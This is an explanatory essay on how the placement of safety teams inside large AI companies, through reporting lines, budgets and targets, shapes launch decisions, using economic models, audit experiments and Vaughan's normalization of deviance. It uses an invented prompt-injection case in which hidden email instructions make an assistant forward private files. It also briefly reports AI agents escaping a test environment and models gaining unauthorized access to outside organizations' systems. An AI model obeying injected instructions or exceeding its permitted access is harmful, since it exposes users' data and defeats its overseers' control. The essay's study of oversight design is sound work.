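# How the place of AI teams inside large companies affects safety decisions

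## What placement means and how it could affect safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models employ some people to make and sell the models and others, called the safety function, to find, assess or stop risks from them. The safety function's placement is its position in the company: which managers oversee it, who controls its budget, and which results it gets credit for. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are parts of much larger companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX are conglomerates in the loose sense that each develops AI alongside other businesses, such as advertising, cloud computing, retail or rockets.

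Accident researchers and bank supervisors debated where to put the people who check risky work long before AI companies faced the question, and much of the evidence comes from their fields.

### A fault two weeks before a launch

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching an AI assistant that reads and answers email. A tester finds that a stranger can make the assistant forward private files by hiding instructions in a message. The trick works about once in fifty attempts, and a proper fix would take five weeks.

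If the tester works for the launch manager, the manager hears of the fault the same afternoon. He knows the product well and can put two engineers on the problem by evening. But his bonus depends on launching on time, and he also writes the summary that his superiors read before they approve the launch. He may honestly judge that one in fifty is tolerable and list the fault as something to repair in the first update. His superiors then never learn that there was a decision to make. The tester, whose next promotion depends on the manager, also learns how the manager likes such reports worded.

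If the tester works for a separate head of safety, she reports the fault to someone who has no stake in the launch date and can take it to the chief executive even if the launch manager objects. But a tester outside the product team may receive the software late, and find the fault three days before the launch or not at all. The safety head may also have only the right to advise.

In the legal department, her superiors will ask whether the fault breaks a law or a contract, and how a written warning would look in court if the company launched anyway. If the legal risk is large, the chief lawyer may be able to stop a launch faster than anyone else. A fault that hurts customers without breaking any rule may get less attention, and the lawyers may ask her to put less in writing. A public policy department, which deals with governments, would look first at how a regulator might react. DIGITIMES's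 *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer of about 90 people to this kind of department.

These are guesses about how people in these jobs behave. The launch manager might postpone the launch without hesitation, and the safety head might be timid.

### Boss, money and targets

An organization chart shows a team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it who can promote, overrule or dismiss its members. It usually leaves out the budget owner, the manager who decides how much money, staff and computing power the team gets. It also leaves out performance metrics, the measured results on which a team's or manager's pay, promotion or standing depends. The reporting line, budget and metrics can each be controlled by different people.

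Suppose the tester again reports to a separate safety head, but the launch manager's budget pays for her post and for the computers on which she runs her tests. Although he cannot dismiss her, he can decide next quarter that the product needs half as many test runs. If the company judges the safety head by the share of reviews the team finishes within five working days, a fault that takes three weeks to understand will damage the safety head's own results, even if no one in the product team asks for a faster review.

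People who design independent safety teams therefore tend to consider more than whom the team reports to. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) drew on advice he had given US congressional staff about NASA's safety office. He wanted the office's leaders to be accountable outside the normal chain of command and to have funds that did not depend on headquarters. He recognized that this was an awkward request, because an organization's leaders would have to authorize and pay for a group whose job was to question their decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about control over frontier AI, adds that whoever challenges a decision should do so before the company acts on it, and that their pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going through.

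### Near the work or apart from it

An embedded team sits inside the unit whose work it checks, while a separate team reports outside that unit. Banks use both arrangements for compliance staff, who check that the bank obeys the rules. A Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, describes some banks that keep all these staff in one department and others that spread them across the business lines.

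The usual argument for embedding is that it gives a safety team earlier and fuller access to the work it checks. In the invented case, a tester in the product team could have tried the hidden-instruction trick on the first rough version, when the problem was easy to fix. The argument for separation is that people find it easier to contradict someone who is not their boss.

Woods thought that a good safety organization needs both advantages, and that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative. It needs an independent voice among senior managers and a part in everyday decisions, such as who may have a waiver from a technical standard. It also has to gather its own information about how the organization really operates and use it to direct repairs. Woods stressed that these demands conflict. A team with a voice among senior managers can lose touch with the work, and managers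 who feel threatened by the team can keep it busy compiling irrelevant counts. He also described a problem he called "cold water and an empty gun", in which the safety team raises questions that halt production but has little to offer when engineers ask for help.

A place on a company's organization chart does not guarantee access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, committed his company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Evaluators with this access might see more than a company's own safety staff would if they worked in a poorly connected department.

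A safety team may see a fault but lack the authority to act on it. Authority here means the power to delay, change or stop a product, in practice and not only on paper. Even on paper, it is scarce at the top of AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, found senior risk officers largely absent. The main exception was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models.

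It is harder to judge from outside how a team's power works in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge than to the number of stops, because a team that persuades people early has less need to stop anything. Even a board with formal final authority can be weak. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies govern the models they use internally, says the value of an outside board depends on who can disband or overrule it, and cites the experience of OpenAI's previous board.

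### The three lines model

Many companies divide risk work using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published the current version in 2020.

The first line makes and delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, gives the example of the research lead for WaveNet, a speech system used in Google Assistant. The second line supplies expertise on risk, monitors the first line and challenges it. A bank's compliance department does this work, and under BIS principles it should be independent, have enough resources and undergo periodic review by internal audit. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett suggests that internal auditors in an AI company could engage a red team, people who attack a system to find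 its faults, to check whether their colleagues had missed any important risk.

Internal audit gets its standing from its placement. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief auditor without management present. Management therefore controls neither the auditor's job nor the audit budget. Second-line staff never have this much independence. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, but the IIA still considers the post part of management because the officer's advice and challenges feed into management's decisions.

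The IIA's explanatory paper *The Three Lines Model* treats the lines as roles rather than parts of an organization chart. One person may hold several roles, and a company may blend or separate the first two lines. For example, a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing first-line work, because she is helping to make the product. If she then judges whether the refusals are good enough, she is doing second-line work on her own product. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he would generally avoid giving them second-line duties.

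The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of the respondents who knew the model said that their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he found was about internal audit alone, and included a small survey of multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units in that survey perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, which does not show that risk actually fell more.

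He also relays the critics' objections. Second-line staff can be too close to the people who seek profit and adopt their attitude to risk. They may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. And when several groups do the checking, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

### The safety team's place and the AI unit's place

An argument about "where safety sits" may be about where the safety team sits inside the AI unit or company, for instance under the launch manager or under a separate safety head. It may instead be about where the whole AI unit sits inside a conglomerate, for instance as a laboratory with its own board, a division under the chief executive, or a department of a product business such as cloud computing.

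A company can make its testers independent of the product team without making its AI unit independent of the wider business, or the reverse. For example, a tester might report to a separate safety head while the entire AI unit belongs to the cloud business. If the safety head and the launch manager disagree, the dispute goes to an executive with a cloud sales target, who has a reason to favor the launch. Conversely, a laboratory might have its own board and secure funding while all its testers report to the people whose models they test. Merging the AI unit with a product division can change a safety team's position even if the team keeps its immediate manager, because the people further up the chain now have different targets.

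Belonging to a large company could also help with safety. In 2022 Schuett observed that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, though these often neglected AI's risks to society, while medium-sized AI laboratories usually had none. A laboratory inside a conglomerate could in principle use its parent's auditors instead of having to set up its own team, as an independent laboratory would.

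### Why cause is hard to establish

As Schuett points out, researchers cannot feasibly assign safety teams to different bosses at random and count the accidents. Companies choose their own structures, and the reasons for their choices may also affect safety. For example, a cautious board may set up a separate safety team, hire better engineers and launch later. Someone who simply compared companies would attribute the combined effect to the safety team. Such comparisons can also make safety departments look less effective than they are. Companies with dangerous products have the most reason to build strong safety departments, so these departments may be associated with more accidents.

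Comparing one company before and after a change does not solve the problem, because companies often reorganize after a disaster. Disasters are rare, so the next few years would probably have been quieter even under the old structure. People are also more careful for a while after a disaster. Woods describes safety organizations that speak up boldly after a failure, then lose influence as the memory fades and the pressure to produce returns. The new structure, luck and temporary caution could each contribute to a good safety record in those years.

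Near misses, events that almost became accidents, would give researchers far more cases to study, but companies seldom publish them and sometimes don't know about them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 records of its own model evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, because a safety team with good access finds more incidents and can make its company look less safe than companies with weaker teams.

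Accident inquiries start from failures, so they can make a common arrangement look like a cause. Suppose investigators study five disasters and find an embedded safety team in four. If four in five companies in the industry embed their safety teams, the investigators should expect about that result even if embedding made no difference. Hindsight adds to the problem because, as Woods notes, signs of danger that were uncertain at the time look strong and unambiguous after a failure.

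Each kind of evidence has strengths and limits. Theory can show what a self-interested manager would do under given targets, but not how often real managers do it. In an experiment, the researcher controls who pays or who hears the warning, so the cause of a difference in behaviour is known, but a short task with small stakes is very different from a product launch. Statistical studies cover many real companies but can adjust only for differences that somebody measured. An inquiry can trace a single warning through a company in great detail, but it doesn't show how often the same structure works well.

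Internal documents preserve what people wrote before they knew the outcome, but the ones that become public are rarely a fair sample. Interviews can reveal pressures that nobody wrote down. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on the experiences of AI red teamers, found that the effectiveness of testing depended on resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities. Testers can describe such pressures from experience, but they are in a much weaker position to know whether a different boss would have changed the decision.

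## What theory predicts about reporting lines, budgets and targets

Economists usually study such problems with models of a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. In a technology company, the principal might be the chief executive and the agent a launch manager. The models assume that the principal cannot see everything the agent does, and that the agent chooses what is best for himself, given his pay and prospects. Their inventors were thinking of teachers, traders and division managers, so applying the models to AI launches takes some extrapolation.

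### Rewarding speed when safety is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay gives teachers a reason to work harder, but also a reason to neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests do not cover. A launch team poses a similar problem. It is easy to check whether a product shipped by the first of March, but much harder to measure how careful the team was, because most careless launches cause no disaster.

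Suppose an employee divides his effort between speed, t₁, and safety, t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The company pays him α₁ for each unit of measured speed and α₂ for each unit of measured safety. He adds effort to each task until a little more would cost him as much as it earns him:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t₁, t₂), for i = 1, 2

Here Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, the extra cost to him of putting slightly more effort into it. If the company cannot measure safety, α₂ is zero.

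In the simplest version of the model, the employee divides a limited amount of attention between speed and safety, and an extra hour takes the same effort on either task. He will therefore work on both only if an extra hour earns the same reward on each. If the company rewards speed at all and doesn't reward safety, he spends every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the company does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their boss asks.

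Tasks usually compete less fiercely than that. For the general case, with safety still unmeasured, the best reward for speed is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is what a little more speed is worth to the company, and B₂ is what a little more safety is worth. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety effort that one more unit of speed effort displaces. The numerator is the value of the extra speed minus the value of the lost safety. The denominator makes the reward weaker if the employee dislikes risk (r) and the measure of speed is noisy (σ²).

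As an invented example, suppose there is no risk, so the denominator equals 1, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of safety. If speed is worth 10 and safety 8, the best reward for speed is 6. If safety is worth 30, the best reward is −5, meaning the company should penalize speed. But the tasks can also help each other. An engineer who automates tests to save time may also make safety work easier, in which case C₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward for speed improves safety. Whether launch bonuses do harm therefore depends on whether speed and safety work compete or help each other, which can't be determined from the theory.

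Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that when a company divides tasks between two people, it should put the hard-to-measure tasks in one job, with weak bonuses, and the easy-to-measure tasks in the other, with strong ones. This is an argument for a separate safety team. The launch manager can keep his bonus, because safety work no longer competes for his hours. However, they warn that a company cannot always separate quality from output. For example, an engineer decides how careful to be while he writes the code, and a tester in another department cannot make that decision for him.

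Rules can partly replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers restrict what people may do when performance is hard to measure, and they explain much of bureaucracy this way. A company that cannot measure caution can still forbid launches until certain tests are complete.

The evidence they cite concerns pay rather than safety. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, handed over at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit, possibly because the companies worried that they would chase sales and let the restaurant run down. But the theory came after these facts, and other explanations could fit them too.

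### A release decision

A launch manager also makes single decisions, which depend partly on how much of each outcome falls on him. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose delaying a launch costs the company 10. Launching now carries a 2% chance of a harm of 10,000, an expected loss of 200. The delay would cut the chance to 0.5%, an expected loss of 50. The company should wait, because the delay costs 10 and reduces the expected loss by 150.

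Suppose a delay would cost 10 and prevent harm of 150. Suppose also that the manager bears the whole cost of the delay, because he misses his target, but only 3% of the harm, because most of the blame and compensation would fall on other people. The delay saves him 4.5 (3% of 150) and costs him 10, so he ships. He would wait only if his share of the harm were more than 10/150, or about 6.7%.

More generally, he waits if

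s × Δp × H > d × D

where s is his share of the harm, Δp the fall in its probability, H its size, d his share of the delay cost and D the size of that cost. The company can change his decision by raising s or by lowering d. Raising s has a limit, because a manager who has lost his bonus and his job has little more to lose. Lowering d may be easier. If the company excused him from more than 55% of the delay cost, he would wait even with 3% of the harm.

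Changing the reporting line would change whose s and d go into the formula. A safety head who bears none of the delay cost would delay a launch for any reduction in risk. She would wait to cut the risk from 2% to 1.99%, even though the delay would cost the company 10 and save it only 1. The launch manager has the opposite bias, so someone above them both has to weigh the cost of delay against the cost of the risk.

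No internal arrangement makes the company bear harm that falls on outsiders. If the company would bear only 5% of the harm, the delay would save it 7.5 and cost it 10, so even a manager who perfectly shared its interests would ship. Only something like liability or regulation could change that decision.

### Formal and real authority

The release example assumes that whoever decides knows the odds. But the executive who approves a launch often knows much less than the people who built the product. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always reject a subordinate's proposal. But if she knows little about the alternatives and thinks his aims are reasonably close to hers, she does better to approve it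 than to choose blindly, and the subordinate then has real authority.

In their model, the boss learns how good each option is with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort. Suppose E is 20% and e is 90%. The boss has the final say on every decision, but she really controls only the 20% where she knows enough to make up her own mind. In another 72% (90% of the other 80%), she knows too little and approves what the subordinate proposes. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens.

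Aghion and Tirole find that several ordinary conditions shift real authority from bosses to their subordinates. A boss with many subordinates has less time for each, so the head of a conglomerate may be especially likely to approve what the AI unit recommends. A boss with an urgent decision investigates briefly or not at all, because waiting forfeits profit. A launch deadline can therefore give the launch team control without any change in the reporting line.

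The subordinate's effort depends on whether he expects it to matter. In the model, the return on his effort is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that the boss will not impose her own choice. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm can benefit from keeping its bosses somewhat overloaded, because their subordinates then show more initiative. By the same logic, a safety team has less reason to look for problems if executives overrule most of what it finds. Giving the team the final say over a narrow class of decisions could make it search harder.

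Formal authority can also affect what people tell their boss. Suppose a subordinate knows something that would help his boss investigate. If she learns the options and picks her favorite, he gets on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own favorite. If she stays ignorant, he gets his own favorite with probability e. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e. A product team that is 80% likely to have a workable plan, and that expects only 30% of the benefit if the boss chooses, will keep quiet.

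In the basic model, a subordinate who holds the right to decide always gains from a better-informed boss, because the boss can advise him but not overrule him. This suggests that a product team may tell a safety head less if she has a veto than if she can only advise. Aghion and Tirole find that the effect can reverse when the two sides want similar things.

### Collusion between the checker and the checked

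Tirole's earlier paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) put a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent and can report it or hide it. If the agent would lose more from the report than the supervisor would gain, they can both benefit from a deal in which he gives her money or a favor and she reports that she found nothing. To prevent this, the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much to her as the agent would give for her silence.

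Suppose a launch manager would lose a bonus of 100 if a fault came out, and the tester would gain 20 by reporting it. If the manager does the tester a favor that costs him 50 and is worth 50 to her, in exchange for her silence, both are better off. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals made before the inspection, in which the supervisor agrees not to look. An auditor would probably find such a deal harder to prove, since there is no hidden report to uncover.

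In an embedded team, the manager may not need to offer the tester a deal, because he already controls the tester's promotion. A separate reporting line removes that form of influence but leaves others. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, give the example of a trader who can offer career opportunities to the risk manager who checks her. They find that such favors threaten independence more as the gap grows between what the trader and the risk manager stand to gain. Société Générale's inquiry into its 2008 trading loss mentioned collusion with a member of its support staff, although a single case is little evidence of how common such deals are.

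Landier and colleagues also ask when an independent risk manager fails without any favors. In their model a trader chooses between a riskier and a safer asset, and a risk manager approves the purchase or refuses it. The trader shares in the gains but not in the losses, so she leans toward the riskier asset. Both of them see a signal of which asset will succeed, and it is right with probability θ. When the signal favors the safer asset, the trader follows it only if

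θ × F(θh₂) × g₂ > (1 − θ) × F((1 − θ)h₁) × g₁

The trader earns g₁ if the riskier asset succeeds and g₂ if the safer one does. The risk manager earns h₁ or h₂. F is the probability that he approves, which rises with what he expects to earn. The left side is what the trader expects to earn if she follows the signal, and the right side is what she expects to earn if she ignores it.

Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time and the chance of approval is proportional to the risk manager's expected reward. These assumptions are illustrative, and they give the following limits:

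| Who approves the purchase | The trader follows the signal if success with the riskier asset pays her less than |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3 times as much |
| A risk manager who earns the same from either asset | 5.4 times as much |
| A risk manager who earns twice as much from the riskier asset | 2.7 times as much |
| A risk manager who earns the same from either asset, with a signal that is right only 60% of the time | 2.25 times as much |

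An independent risk manager makes a bad proposal less likely to pass, which discourages the trader from making it. But his influence is limited, and steeper trader bonuses can outweigh it even if his own job stays the same. He is also less effective when he has poor information. This may be a serious problem for frontier AI, since a reviewer has little basis for refusing a model if the tests reveal little about whether it is dangerous.

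Landier and colleagues suggest a remedy through budgets, in which a bank charges its traders more for capital when the information about an investment is unfavorable. In their model, a high enough surcharge always makes the trader act on that information. Landier and colleagues also quote the Swiss bank UBS's admission that it had passed cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for what each business did. An AI company might similarly give a product less computing power or marketing money while its test results are poor. How well this worked would depend on the quality of the tests, and someone other than the product's own manager would have to set the cuts.

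### Trading access for authority

A simple calculation, again with illustrative numbers, weighs an embedded team's better access against a separate team's greater independence.

Suppose an embedded team spots 80% of the serious faults in a product and persuades the company to act on 30% of those, so it stops 24% of all serious faults. A separate team spots only 50% but gets action on 60% of those, so it stops 30%. The separate team does better in this example, even though it spots fewer faults.

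The separate team loses its advantage if its detection rate falls to 40%, because 60% of 40% is 24%, the same share of faults that the embedded team stops. A product manager who pays for the separate team's test runs could cause this by cutting them. If the team then spotted only 35% of the faults, it would stop 21%.

The embedded team could also stop as many faults as the separate team without moving, if the company acted on 37.5% of the faults the team spotted instead of 30%. Requiring an executive outside the product unit to answer every serious finding in writing might achieve this more cheaply than a reorganization. A company could also seat its testers with the product team but have a separate safety head control their pay. If these testers spotted 70% of the faults and got the company to act on half of those, they would stop 35% of all faults.

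The calculation treats all faults as equally harmful and ignores false alarms. If the separate team misses mainly the subtle faults, and those are the most dangerous, stopping 30% of faults could be worse than stopping 24%. The calculation also treats access and authority as independent, whereas Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that giving a reviewer more power may make people tell her less.

### Deviations that become normal

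In all these models, someone knowingly acts in their own interest. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks that organizations can take disastrous risks without any such calculation. She developed her account from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the subject of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) contrasts this account with the common picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty.

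Diane Vaughan's best-known concept is the normalization of deviance. When a product behaves in a way its designers did not predict, the team first treats this as a heightened risk, then investigates, finds an explanation and concludes that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion becomes the official view, and the team judges the next anomaly against it. Each decision looks reasonable by the standard of the one before, while the product moves further from its original design.

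Suppose the company with the email assistant accepts that the hidden-instruction trick works in 2% of attempts. The trick works a quarter more often on the next version, and the reviewers accept this because the increase over the last version is small. If they do this four times, the rate reaches 4.9%, although nobody decided that the company could tolerate more than twice the original rate. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule, and months without an incident would make every approval look sound.

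Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, describes how an organization's structure keeps knowledge from the people who need it, even if nobody wants to hide anything. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. A tester may write ten pages with careful caveats, her manager may reduce them to a paragraph, and the executive may see a green status marker on a slide. Meanwhile, a team working on a calendar product may have found a related weakness, with no one in a position to see that the two minor problems together make a major one.

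Vaughan thinks that pressure to produce played a critical part in the NASA case, but that an organization's history, habits and structure also shape which choices its staff consider reasonable. The launch manager in the release example knows that he is running a 2% risk, while a manager in the situation Vaughan describes would sincerely estimate the risk as much lower.

She cites research that casts doubt on the amoral calculator, including an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. As evidence on the other side, she acknowledges that executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment admitted knowing it was illegal. A lack of recorded calculation is also weak evidence that no one calculated, because people who knowingly risk other people's safety have good reason not to write it down.

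### Where the remedies differ

If the economists are right, a company should change what managers stand to gain and lose. It could reduce launch bonuses, hold managers responsible for later harm or give the decision to someone without a launch target. Vaughan considers punishment, forced resignation and ethics training appropriate but incomplete, because they don't change the social context that led to the decision, and that context will tend to lead to the same decision again.

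The two accounts can differ widely, as the release example shows. Suppose that after years of accepted anomalies the manager believes the delay would cut the risk only from 0.2% to 0.15%. He would then estimate that the delay saves 5 and costs 10, so he would ship even if he personally bore all the harm. A bonus scheme that only makes him share the company's losses will not change his mind. He needs a better estimate, perhaps from outsiders who took no part in the earlier approvals, or from a failure limit that the company wrote down before the first test and will not let the team revise.

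The two accounts also give different reasons to worry about a separate safety team. In the economic models, the team fails if it lacks information or if someone can buy its goodwill. Vaughan's account adds that a new department creates another boundary for information to cross. An independent team that has reviewed the same product for years may also have come to accept the same anomalies as the people who built it. On this view, rotating reviewers and sending them the raw test results would help, even if there were nothing wrong with their pay or reporting line.

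A reward for reporting faults should work well on a tester who knows of a fault and fears her boss, but it will do little for one who has come to think of the fault as normal. To learn about that fault, the company would have to ask testers to report every departure from the original design, including those the team has already explained.

Some of these differences can be tested. If managers are calculating, their decisions should change soon after a change in their pay or their boss, and their records may show signs of concealment, such as softened reports or findings passed on only by word of mouth. If deviations have become normal, new incentives should change little at first, and the records should show people openly discussing and approving the deviations.

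## Experiments on who pays, who is told and what is rewarded

Researchers can test some of these predictions by changing people's pay or boss and seeing what they report. They have done this with pollution auditors, companies' internal auditors and bank loan officers. None of these people tests AI, but they all judge risks, and their employer or client might prefer to hear that those risks are small.

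### Who hires and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must file an environmental audit every year. Each factory picks its own auditor and pays the fee. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred auditors from serving one factory for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, both auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the measurements.

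Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which the researchers chose each factory's auditor by lottery and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual fee and enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fund tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

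The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat some readings there too, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About 56% of the repeat readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a factory would look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

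Under the new system, the auditors' overstatement shrank from 29 points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they had not chosen, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Better reports also led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely took harsh action over smaller violations, so those factories had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator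 threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was less than 50%.

The central fund may not account for all of these results, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the checking all at once. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business, whoever paid. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and report as they had before.

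There are some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend and the comparison group, when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus began for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at factories outside the new system, perhaps because they realized someone could check them there too.

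If an AI company paid its testers from a central budget but let the product manager choose them and had nobody repeat their tests, it would copy only part of the Gujarat system. The outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire could face the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors if the companies choose and pay them.

### Whom the auditor tells

Internal auditors are company employees, so they cannot be as independent as an auditor chosen by lottery. Companies usually address this by having them report to the board's audit committee instead of to management. The committee is made up of directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors.

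In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this remedy, a direct line to the board meant to protect auditors' independence, in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors were less frank with the audit committee than with management, giving lower assessments of fraud risk when they reported to the committee.

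According to Norman and colleagues, this was because the auditors saw more personal threat in taking a high risk rating to the committee than in taking it to managers. In a report on the study with the same title, the Internal Audit Foundation points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave audit committees in the United States much more authority over internal audit. A committee with that authority may protect auditors from managers, but it is also a powerful boss.

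With the email assistant, this might work as follows. A tester can tell the launch manager that a fault looks serious, and if she is wrong, the two of them forget about it. If she tells the board, the launch may stop, several executives will have to explain themselves, and people will remember who raised the alarm. So she may wait until she is surer, or describe the fault in milder terms.

In a later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. They varied whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the committee, and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. When the company used it as a training ground, auditors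 who reported to senior management rated the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the committee, as advocates of a direct line to the board would expect. But when it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings.

The auditors also recommended the investment more strongly to the audit committee than to management, which Hoos and colleagues had not expected. This result resembles the earlier surprise but does not replicate it, because it concerns the final recommendation instead of the risk rating. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, found that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to change Australian internal auditors' willingness to report problems.

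These studies give little reason to expect that reporting to the board will by itself make people more frank. The training-ground result is a reason to ask where safety testers expect to work next. If most of them hope to move into product management, they have a reason to please product managers even if they report to someone else.

The subject of a warning may matter too. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to call a fault a material weakness, the most serious grade, if it concerned the "tone at the top" than if it concerned a specific process. A tester might similarly find it easier to report a broken filter than to report that executives dismiss bad test results.

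Auditors have some reason to be afraid outside the laboratory. *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (FM Magazine, 2015) describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay away from high-risk areas. Some had been told they would lose their jobs, and others reported budget cuts. The survey does not show which reporting line would have protected them best.

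Outsiders may trust the direct reporting line more than it deserves. In *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions*, 84 business students acting as investors found a company's disclosures more credible when the chief auditor reported to the audit committee on strategy and to the chief executive on administration than when the auditor reported to the finance chief on both.

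These experiments don't show that a safety team should report to the product manager, because they measured only what auditors said. A cautious warning to a board that acts may do more good than a blunt one to a manager who ignores it. But a company that lets safety staff report directly to the board should also consider what happens to those who do. It could, for example, send the board the raw test results along with the tester's summary, so that less depends on how the summary is worded.

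### What the pay scheme rewards

Loan officers face a version of the multitask model's conflict between speed and safety. A bank can count approved loans immediately, but it takes months to learn which ones are bad.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six applications under a randomly assigned pay scheme. The table shows the payments for each decision in rupees. The last column follows from these payments, assuming that an officer cares only about the money and can end a session in debt.

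| Scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined | Approving pays better if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Penalty for bad loans | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The loan officers approved about 71% of applications under the baseline scheme and about 8 percentage points more under the volume bonus. A purely self-interested officer would have approved everything under the bonus without reading it. Cole and colleagues think the officers held back out of concern for their careers and reputations. Still, the extra approvals included many bad loans, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan.

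The penalty scheme made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that would default, while their overall approval rate fell only slightly. They also studied the applications more closely. When they had to pay 3 rupees to open each extra section of a file, they opened about one more section per application than under the baseline scheme.

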